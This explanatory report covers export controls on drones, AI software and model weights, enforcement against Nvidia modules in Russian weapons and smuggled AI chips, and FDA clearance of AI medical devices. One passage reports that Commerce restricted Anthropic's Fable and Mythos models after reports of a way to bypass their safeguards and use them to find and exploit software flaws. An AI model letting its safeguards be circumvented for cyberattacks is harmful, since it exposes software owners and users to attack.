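The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among 35 governments, covers bigger aircraft. Members carry it out through their own export laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only on rare occasions. Category II includes other drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload, and members have more freedom to approve those.

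These limits apply to any uncrewed aircraft, whether a person or software flies it, but not to crewed aircraft. Adding autonomy can therefore bring a plane under the regime. A small cargo plane that carries a tonne for 1,000 kilometres is outside the regime while it has a pilot aboard. If a company installs a system that lets it fly with nobody aboard, it becomes a drone above both Category I limits. The American version of 9A012 also covers equipment "specially designed" to convert a crewed aircraft into a listed drone, so the conversion kit may need its own licence.

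The United States has loosened the rule for large drones without changing the numerical thresholds. It began proposing amendments to the other members in 2017, and when they had not agreed by July 2020, the administration acted alone. *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (Ortagus, 2020) announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American drone, flies much slower than that. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* defends the change as an interpretation within the guidelines that states when a government may overcome the presumption of denial.

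Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the State Department went further in September 2025 and began reviewing requests for drones much as it does those for crewed fighter aircraft, which are outside the regime. Reuters, which Kuramitsu cites, expected the change to allow a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. American officials complained that the old approach had ceded the market to Turkey and China.

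The 2020 reading is easier to defend, because the guidelines let governments overcome a presumption of denial and a speed limit separates slow surveillance drones from cruise missiles. Treating a Category I drone like a fighter comes close to deleting the entry for such drones, since the regime expressly distinguishes crewed from uncrewed aircraft. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the drone rules could legitimise relaxing those for conventionally armed missiles. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that the 2025 change is modest and the presumption of denial needs more radical reform. Each government in the regime issues its own licences, so the American reading takes effect for American drones whether or not the other 34 agree.

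Commerce has kept the old limit for civilian drones in one place, its licence exception for allies. A January 2026 rule extends that exception to long-range cargo and spraying drones, but only if they can't carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

### Attempts to control AI itself

In January 2020 the United States added one kind of AI software to its dual-use list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), the control applied to programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images, to analyse aerial or satellite pictures and three-dimensional scans.

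The control applied only to programs with four features. A program had to give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle; adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation; train a network on them; and find the same object in new imagery. A few scripts that did the same work without a graphical interface were outside the control. The finished network on the survey drone was also outside it, because the control applied to the training tool.

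The control was deliberately narrow. In 2018 Congress had told the executive branch to identify and control emerging technologies. When Commerce asked for comments on broad categories, including AI in general, companies and universities objected that wide controls would damage American research while foreigners carried on. Commerce put the geospatial software in a temporary category, where, as Seidel notes, an item stays for one year unless Commerce extends the period or moves the item to a permanent entry. Commerce extended the period for this software to January 2022. No permanent entry appears to have followed, so an exporter should check the current supplement of temporary entries before assuming that such software is free of the control.

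The next attempt concerned *model weights*, the numbers that a network learns in training and that, with its architecture, make up the working model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful models, and extended it to some weights produced abroad in facilities that depend on American technology. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover weights that a developer had published. It would not have covered the drone either, because training a compact recognition network for a few hundred passes over 100,000 pictures takes something like 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the threshold.

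Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". In May 2026 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in force and only its enforcement had stopped, though many people had taken the announcement for a repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, effective 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the entry for weights.

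Between those two dates, Commerce controlled two models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed reports of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Commerce exempted some trusted partners for Mythos on 26 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June that withdrew the requirement. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency had reviewed the original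 decision, and that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress none needed to.

The letter relied on the catch-all for military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It also treated access to a model as an export, contrary to the bureau's published opinions on remote software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the regulations, because a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to many questions. The essay answers that American rules already exempt *object code*, the machine-readable form of a program, from the controls on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct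 source code from it. The essay's argument is the stronger one for ordinary users, but it doesn't cover foreign employees who handle the weights themselves. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later.

The November 2026 rule avoids this dispute by controlling hardware. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Unlike the ordinary rule on American content, this control still applies when the chips are built into foreign-made equipment, whatever their share of its value.

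As of December 2026, no entry on a U.S. export control list covers model weights themselves. The government can still control a particular model by letter, though no court has decided whether it can treat access to a model as an export. Exporters of weights should check the same end-use rules as exporters of drones.

### What the lists miss

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2026 that export controls "have not kept pace" with the commercial drone market. Any change to the Wassenaar list needs the consent of every member, including Russia. Governments have increasingly added items to their own lists without waiting for that consent. In 2025 the EU added quantum computers and some advanced chips to its list after Wassenaar members failed to agree on them. This is faster, but a buyer can turn to a country that hasn't added the same items.

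Software that anyone can download leaves a larger gap. American rules exempt published software, and the European list has a similar exemption for software in the public domain, with exceptions for some encryption. Suppose a militia buys drones that can fly for 25 minutes from a shop and adds a free recognition model that one of its members has retrained on pictures of soldiers. No control list covers the drones, the model is exempt, and the retraining took place abroad. Only the end-use rules could have stopped the sale, but the shop knew nothing about the plan.

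Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to apply at other chokepoints. Chips are one, and the November rule concentrates on them. Chip controls are poorly suited to the militia's network because it can be retrained on an ordinary gaming computer.

Governments could add a recognition function to the drone entry, as the Munitions List already does for swarming. The parameter would be hard to choose. An engineer can time a drone's flight in still air and get the same result as the exporter, but the measured accuracy of a recognition network depends on the test images, as it does in a weapons review. An entry covering any ability to recognise vehicles would avoid this problem, but it would also cover survey drones that count cars.

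## How breaches of export controls on AI-equipped goods are found and punished

Most evidence of export control breaches turns up after the goods have arrived, because the buyer has no reason to complain and customs officers open only a small share of parcels. For example, a company that sends a controlled AI module to Russia with false papers breaks the law on the day it ships, but investigators may not learn of it until somebody takes the module out of a crashed drone.

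### How a breach comes to light

The most direct evidence of a breach comes from wreckage. Technicians take a downed drone apart, photograph the circuit boards and read the markings. If a serial number survives, the manufacturer can look up which distributor bought the part, and investigators can follow the invoices from there. Drone makers sometimes try to prevent this tracing. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a Czech motor in a Russian attack drone with tape over the maker's logo.

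Evidence from wreckage can lead to criminal charges. In December 2024 American prosecutors charged two men over the navigation system of a drone that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan that January. FBI analysts had identified the system's Iranian maker from the drone's wreckage. Italy arrested the maker's founder but released him a few weeks later without extraditing him.

Customs data show trade on a larger scale. Russian import declarations name the seller, the buyer and the goods, and researchers can search them for a brand or model. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, the Finnish broadcaster Yle searched them for Nvidia, the American chip company, and found that more than 300 companies had supplied its products to Russia since the 2022 invasion, most only once. A declaration alone doesn't prove a breach, because the seller's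 own country may allow the sale. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) describes an Indian pharmaceutical company that shipped 1,111 servers to Russia, 998 of them with Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Indian law permitted the exports, although American controls on re-exports can still apply to such servers.

A company's history can also point to a breach. Helsinki Times' *Finnish firm linked to Russia arms exports under criminal probe* reports that Finnish Customs suspects one company of supplying Russia with €2.7 million of processors, microchips and other parts in 2022 and 2023. Before the war, the company had worked in wooden art and tourism and had exported nothing.

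Insiders know things that are missing from customs records, such as who typed a false address. The US Treasury can pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in sanctions cases above $1 million. Some companies report themselves, because voluntary disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a Commerce Department fine. Agents can also pose as customers and ask for delivery to a forbidden destination. If the seller agrees and suggests a false label, prosecutors have good evidence that the seller knew the sale was illegal.

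### What the authorities can do

The mildest measure is to refuse a licence, which affects only exporters who apply for one. The US Commerce Department can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, one of the American lists of restricted buyers. A committee of government agencies decides this without a trial. In the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), the committee listed two Indian companies for supplying American components to a buyer for Russian drone production, and set a policy of refusing all licences for them. The owners of a listed company can get around the listing by starting again under another name.

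For breaches of the main American export law, the Commerce Department can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It doesn't have to prove intent, so it can fine a company for an honest mistake. It can also bar an offender from handling American exports. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully. They also need the defendant in custody, which is difficult if the defendant lives in China or Russia.

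### Nvidia modules in Russian drones

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for running neural networks in robots, cameras and drones. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, but Ukrainian investigators have found Jetsons in Russian weapons since 2023.

| Weapon | Module | Finding published |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 attack drone | Jetson TX2 | March 2023 |
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin, inside a Chinese Leetop A203 computer | 9 June 2025 |
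| MS001, a version of the Shahed-136 drone | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | 27 June 2025 |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | 12 August 2026 |
| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | August 2026 |

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, which examined the wreck, published the MS001 entry as *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025). *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports the V2U finding and quotes the agency as saying that the drone can search for and select targets by itself.

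A module found in wreckage proves that the computer was aboard, but not what it did. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reports that the agency said only that the part found in the cruise missile "may indicate" the use of AI. The evidence is stronger for the Molniya, because Ukrainian investigators concluded that one of these drones chose its own target when it hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that the modules photographed in the recovered drones were Jetson Orins.

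The modules' export classification has little to do with AI. NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* page lists the company's own classifications of its products, without any warranty that they are right. A reply in *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, puts a related model, the Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial, in entry 5A992.c. That entry covers mass-market goods with encryption, which exporters can send to ordinary customers in most countries, including China, without a licence. According to another thread, *AGX Xavier and Orin Export Information*, the American military list doesn't cover Xavier or Orin modules. If the modules in the drones have the same classification as the Xavier Industrial, a distributor could lawfully sell them in Shenzhen, while a sale to Russia has needed a licence since 2022.

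That difference helps explain how the modules reach Russian drones. Distributors and resellers sell them widely, and Faragasso found several of the Lancet's parts on Alibaba, a Chinese wholesale site. Jackson cites customs data showing that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including Jetson TX2 systems, entered Russia through Hong Kong sellers between August and December 2023. In the V2U, a Chinese company had already built the module into its own computer. The rule on American content may cover that computer too, but American investigators have no power to search a Chinese warehouse. The public evidence shows these channels better than the path of any single module, though Ukrainian intelligence named two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying or assembling the V2U's components.

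Nvidia replied in 2025 that the modules were consumer products for students, developers and startups, and promised to cut off any distributor that broke American export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that Nvidia added in 2026 that resellers trade in used Jetsons and that it can't track products after sale. That is a fair point about a $250 circuit board, but Nvidia could still audit its distributors and check large orders. *Nvidia chips and Israeli technology reach Russian weapons via China* (2026), from the campaigning outlet YAC News, points out that Nvidia's developer blog called the Orin NX ideal for products such as drones.

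Governments have acted mostly against intermediaries. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the Chinese drone maker Autel to its Entity List for its part in shipping controlled goods to Russia. It also stopped exporters from using an exception for consumer devices to send lower-level graphics processors to Russia. DroneXL's *US Blacklists 15 Chinese Companies* (2025) describes further listings in October 2025, after investigators had found American parts in Houthi and Hamas drones. YAC News reports that Commerce then added no company to the list until at least late November 2026. In Finland, prosecutors have charged the head of a company that sent Nvidia chips to an EU-sanctioned firm in St Petersburg.

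### Prosecutions over AI chips

The biggest American cases involve servers full of powerful chips, which Chinese buyers want for training and running large AI models. These servers contain no recognition software and aren't part of any weapon.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, while the company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). In the week of the indictment, senators urged the Commerce Secretary in a letter to consider pausing licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China, and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

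On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The three-count indictment concerns servers containing American graphics processors (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). On 8 December, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three defendants in an indictment that replaced an earlier one (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Of all these defendants, only Sun has been convicted.

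In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in an older case. The company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in the wider scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The change didn't excuse earlier shipments, because the offence is exporting without the licence required at the time.

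Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds that shell companies and false paperwork hid the real buyer in each of four federal cases since 2025. Dennis adds that the agency policing the trade has a small fraction of the money involved. A July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee website raised concerns about the agency's staffing and a slowdown in enforcement, citing press reports of low morale.

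### Where software enters the cases

The breach in these prosecutions concerns the hardware, its destination and how the export documents described both. Prosecutors can use a server's serial number, weight and shipping label to show a jury where it was meant to go and where it went, but a file may leave no such evidence.

The network that picks targets for the Russian drones, like the one the imagined militia retrained for itself, may never have crossed an American border. The module it runs on did come from abroad, so export law can treat the module's shipment as a breach without covering the network that recognises people.

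Selling software to a customer on a restricted list can still lead to heavy penalties. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold design software and hardware to a Chinese military university on the Entity List, partly under another name. Because the case depended on who the customer was, prosecutors didn't have to show what the software could do. The same approach would work against a company that knowingly sent a recognition network to a listed drone maker, even if the network was on no control list. A case that depended on what the network could do would be much harder to prove.

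### Whether controls slow the spread of AI-equipped weapons

Supporters of export controls argue that Russia still depends on foreign parts. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia has not fully replaced foreign high-tech components with its own. A Kyiv School of Economics study (KSE, 2023) found that companies in the countries imposing sanctions made a high share of the components in Russia's main drones. Faragasso argues that a few Western suppliers form a choke point, and recommends that manufacturers sell critical parts directly and stop sending some of them to China. Making a part scarcer should slow designers who can't easily replace it.

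Critics point out that many controlled goods still reach Russia. The Nvidia part in the Monochrome missile dates from March 2025, three years after the invasion began. Nearly 80 of the sellers in Yle's data have appeared on American or European sanctions lists, but more than 200 have not. Listing also does little against a company that makes one shipment and disappears. Official import figures can also mislead. TechSpot notes that recorded Russian imports of Intel processors fell by 95 per cent in 2024, yet one Russian computer maker said it had bought about 30 per cent more processors than the year before.

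*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in June 2025. It attributes this more to immature technology than to missing chips, so the slow arrival of these drones is weak evidence that export controls are working. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve and hit a pile of debris. Both armies turned to drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. A year later, Ukrainian officials described a group of about six drones that flew over Zaporizhzhia without any radio traffic.

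Weapons like these need only small quantities of modules. The institute cites reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 Jetson-equipped drones a day in 2025. At one module each, that is between about 11,000 and 18,000 modules a year. If Russian buyers paid $500 apiece, double the American retail price of the cheapest Orin kit, they would spend $5.5 million to $9 million a year. Yle's total of $108 million over nearly five years averages more than $20 million a year, but it covers all Nvidia products, and many were not Jetsons. A year's supply of modules would fit in a few hundred suitcases, and controls would have to stop most of it to ground the drones.

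Export controls may have some effect despite the leaks, since nobody knows how many AI drones Russia would have built without them. Prices would be better evidence of this than wreckage. If Russian factories pay five times the normal price for a module, or wait months for it, the controls are hindering them. A small mark-up would suggest that the controls are mostly a nuisance. Ukraine's database doesn't show how well the controls work, because it lists types of component, not how many of each were found. Its nine Nvidia entries, among 6,377 in mid-November 2026, could represent nine weapons or thousands.

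The case for controls is stronger for the chips that train large models than for the modules used in attack drones. A data centre needs thousands of these chips in one place, along with a lot of electricity and regular maintenance, so a buyer has more trouble hiding them and a supplier has more chances to notice a breach. An attack drone needs one cheap module, which is destroyed on the drone's first mission.

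## Getting an AI-enabled medical device cleared and changed in the United States

In the United States, a company generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its test results before it can sell software for diagnosing patients. It sometimes has to do so again before updating the software.

Suppose a start-up trains a neural network on CT angiograms, head scans that show the brain's arteries. When the network finds a suspected clot blocking a large artery, it messages a stroke specialist's phone. Doctors can remove such a clot, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual order.

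### Whether the software is a device

Under federal law, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its cure, treatment or prevention. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) reprints the full definition, which also covers articles intended to affect the body's structure or functions and excludes products that work mainly by chemical action, such as drugs. Because the definition depends on intended use, the start-up could sell its network to anatomists for measuring arteries without selling a device, but it sells one when it offers the same network to hospitals for finding strokes. A label stating that a doctor makes the final decision doesn't change this, because helping a doctor diagnose is still use in diagnosis.

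In December 2016 Congress took some software for clinicians out of the definition, in the 21st Century Cures Act. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a client note from a law firm, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. Its maker doesn't intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
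2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The stroke software analyses an image, so it is a device. The start-up could try to avoid this by redesigning it to read only a radiologist's typed notes. That version would avoid the condition on images, but it would probably still be a device, because the FDA thinks a clinician with minutes to act can't independently review the software's reasons.

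### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The new guidance is final, but it only explains how FDA interprets the law and is not legally binding.

The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that recommended one treatment without listing alternatives was a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. For instance, a program could recommend a specific approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington notes that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency still considers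 these programs devices and could reverse its choice not to regulate them.

The FDA treats some risk scores the same way. Gonzalez and Newberger give the example of a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will not require authorisation for it. If the program instead predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance, its maker needs authorisation. Nobody outside the agency knows where the cutoff falls between 24 hours and several years.

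The guidance also allows a program, such as a language model, to turn a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided it never analyses the scan. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a warning that the clinician may not catch a wrong recommendation. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, though the guidance itself never mentions AI. It changes nothing for makers of software that advises patients directly, because the exclusion covers only advice for professionals.

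The FDA revised its policy on wellness products the same day, and the revision shows how much a product's regulation depends on its intended use. It had earlier warned the maker of the WHOOP wristband that estimating blood pressure was inherently diagnostic. A wristband can now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if its maker sells it purely for wellness, makes no claims about disease and meets a few other conditions.

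### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no application. Class II includes CT scanners and most diagnostic software, and Class III includes devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the number of AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026 and how long each authorisation took.

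| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show | AI devices, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to that one | 84; median 170.5 days for an ordinary application |
| De Novo | The device is a new type of low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any special ones for the type, can make it safe and effective | 2, after 328 and 485 days |
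| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | The device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials | None |

The earlier device in a 510(k) application is called the *predicate*. A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Its technology may differ if that raises no new kinds of safety question, so a neural network can use an older program as its predicate.

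The American company Viz.ai had no predicate when it applied with software like the start-up's, so the FDA authorised its product, ContaCT, by the De Novo route on 13 February 2018. The intended use, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073*, calls ContaCT a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". The decision created a Class II category for software that flags urgent scans, which let later companies use the 510(k) route. The start-up can therefore name Viz.ai's software, or a rival's, as its predicate.

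### What evidence the FDA asks for

A Class II category usually has special controls, which are requirements that every product in it must meet. For software that flags urgent scans, the maker must describe the algorithm and report its accuracy with a margin of error. It must also show that the alerts work as triage, for example by shortening the wait before a clinician looks at an urgent scan. According to Innolitics' *K223042*, the results must be broken down by relevant factors, such as disease stage and imaging equipment, and the label must list the compatible scanners. A buyer should therefore be able to see if the software does well on one manufacturer's scanners and badly on another's.

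Imaging Technology News (2018) reported that ContaCT flagged 90 per cent of scans with a blockage (its *sensitivity*) and left alone 90 per cent of scans without one (its *specificity*). The software also reportedly notified the specialist faster than usual practice in over 95 per cent of cases, saving 52 minutes on average. These figures came from past cases. According to Innolitics' *ContaCT*, the software's maker took the usual notification times from past radiology reports and compared them with the software's performance in a standalone study.

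If a hospital takes 1,000 such scans a month and 50 show a blockage, software with these scores flags 45 of the 50 and sends 95 false alerts, so about two alerts in three are false. The specialist loses a few minutes on each false alert, and the five patients whom the software misses wait as long as they would have without it. That is a good reason to treat the software as a moderate risk, as long as doctors don't start to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine.

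### Adding AI to a device already on sale

If a company adds a stroke alert to an FDA-cleared program for viewing scans, the program now analyses scans as well as displaying them. This is a major change of intended use, so the company needs a new clearance, with a product that flags strokes as the predicate. A company that replaces the old algorithm in its own stroke software with a neural network has an easier task, because the intended use stays the same and the earlier version can serve as the predicate. The company still has to test the new network.

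A company can file a Special 510(k), which gets a shorter review, for some changes to its own cleared device. Innolitics counted 12 of these for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, with a median review time of 29 days. Dexcom used one to add AI-generated insights to a glucose sensor sold without a prescription. In 2024, Dexcom had also added a generative AI feature that gives wellness advice to its sensors' users, and MedTech Dive reports that the company thought this feature needed no application.

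Viz.ai used the short route to update its stroke software, which it had renamed Viz LVO. The 510k Database's *K223042 Viz LVO ContaCT* shows that the FDA cleared the update in 22 days in October 2022. A rival that filed an ordinary application for its own stroke software a week before Viz.ai waited 161 days, according to the dates in the FDA's database. Viz.ai's algorithm was "locked", meaning it doesn't keep learning in use.

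### When a change needs a new application

A company with a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. If it corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, it only has to record the change, but retraining a network can alter the result for any scan. If the start-up retrained its network every three months and filed an ordinary application each time, the next version would be ready while the FDA was still reviewing the last one.

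Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by giving the FDA express power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the company intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks that it fixes in advance.
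- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The current guidance, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps these parts and applies to all three routes to market. A plan can cover changes that engineers make and changes the software makes by itself as it learns. The test scans must be independent of the training scans and should generally come from different hospitals. The FDA may also require the company to report when a changed device doesn't work as intended. A plan therefore settles in advance how the law treats an update, a question the mine and laser treaties leave open.

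### Three updates to the stroke software

Suppose the start-up's first application includes a plan listing two kinds of change: retraining on scans from more hospitals, and adding scanners from two more manufacturers. For each update, the protocol requires a test on 400 scans with a blockage and 400 without. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for luck in the choice of scans, must be at least 85 per cent for both sensitivity and specificity. The original network scored 90 per cent on both, with a lower end of about 87 per cent.

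| Update | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retraining on 20,000 more scans | 92% (89%) | 89% (86%) | In the plan, and passes |
| 2. Support for another manufacturer's scanners | 94% (91%) | 86% (82%) | In the plan, but fails |
| 3. Alerts for bleeding in the brain | 95% (92%) | 95% (92%) | Outside the plan |

The start-up can release the first update at once, although specificity has dropped by a point. It can't release the second, because that version falls outside the limits the start-up promised before it saw the results. In the hospital with 1,000 scans a month, the second version would catch two more blockages and send 38 more false alerts, a trade-off some stroke doctors would gladly accept. The start-up can retrain and test again, or it can file a new application and argue for the trade-off.

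Retesting makes a lucky pass more likely. A network whose true specificity is exactly 85 per cent has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one test by luck. If the start-up tested 20 such versions on separate sets of scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 per cent. If it reused one set, its engineers would gradually tailor the network to those scans. A careful protocol therefore limits the number of attempts and requires fresh scans.

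The third update needs a new submission however accurate it is, because the plan doesn't mention bleeding and the software would have a new intended use. The start-up would also need one if it lowered its pass mark to 80 per cent so that the second update would pass. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) confirms that both departures from the plan and changes outside it require a new submission.

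Plans also affect competitors. A company that names the start-up's software as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan, so nobody can gain clearance by matching a version that the FDA never reviewed. But if the updates have raised sensitivity from 90 to 94 per cent, the competitor only has to match 90 per cent.

### How many devices and how many plans

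The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. The agency warns that the list isn't comprehensive, because it finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Imaging devices dominate, with radiology accounting for 59 of the 86 devices that Innolitics counted in the second quarter of 2026.

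The FDA's database records whether each clearance includes a change plan, but there appears to be no public running total. Innolitics found that 12 of the 86 authorisations (14 per cent) referred to a plan. One of the 12 was for Brainomix software that measures areas of possible bleeding on head scans. The share across the whole list must be much smaller, since most entries date from before companies began using plans. A plan takes work, because a company has to decide what it will change, and how it will test each change, before the FDA has cleared the first version.

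### Generative models

Generative AI produces new text or images, whereas the stroke software only decides whether to send an alert. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But UpDoc announced in June that it had clearance for what it calls the first device with language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) reports that the device is software for managing type 2 diabetes and that the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. The spokesperson and UpDoc could both be right if the FDA doesn't count a device as generative when its language model only holds the conversation and other software makes the medical calculation, but neither statement confirms this.

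*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes cleared software that finds and marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Aidoc's First Read goes further and drafts the text of the radiology report. The FDA has given it breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Under a pilot scheme called TEMPO, some companies can use generative products with patients and collect data without prior authorisation. One of these companies offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

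In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and proposes no rules. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. A tester can't try every input and output of a model that writes free text, so the FDA suggests assessing competence, much as medical boards assess doctors, with benchmark tests before sale and monitoring afterwards. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring.

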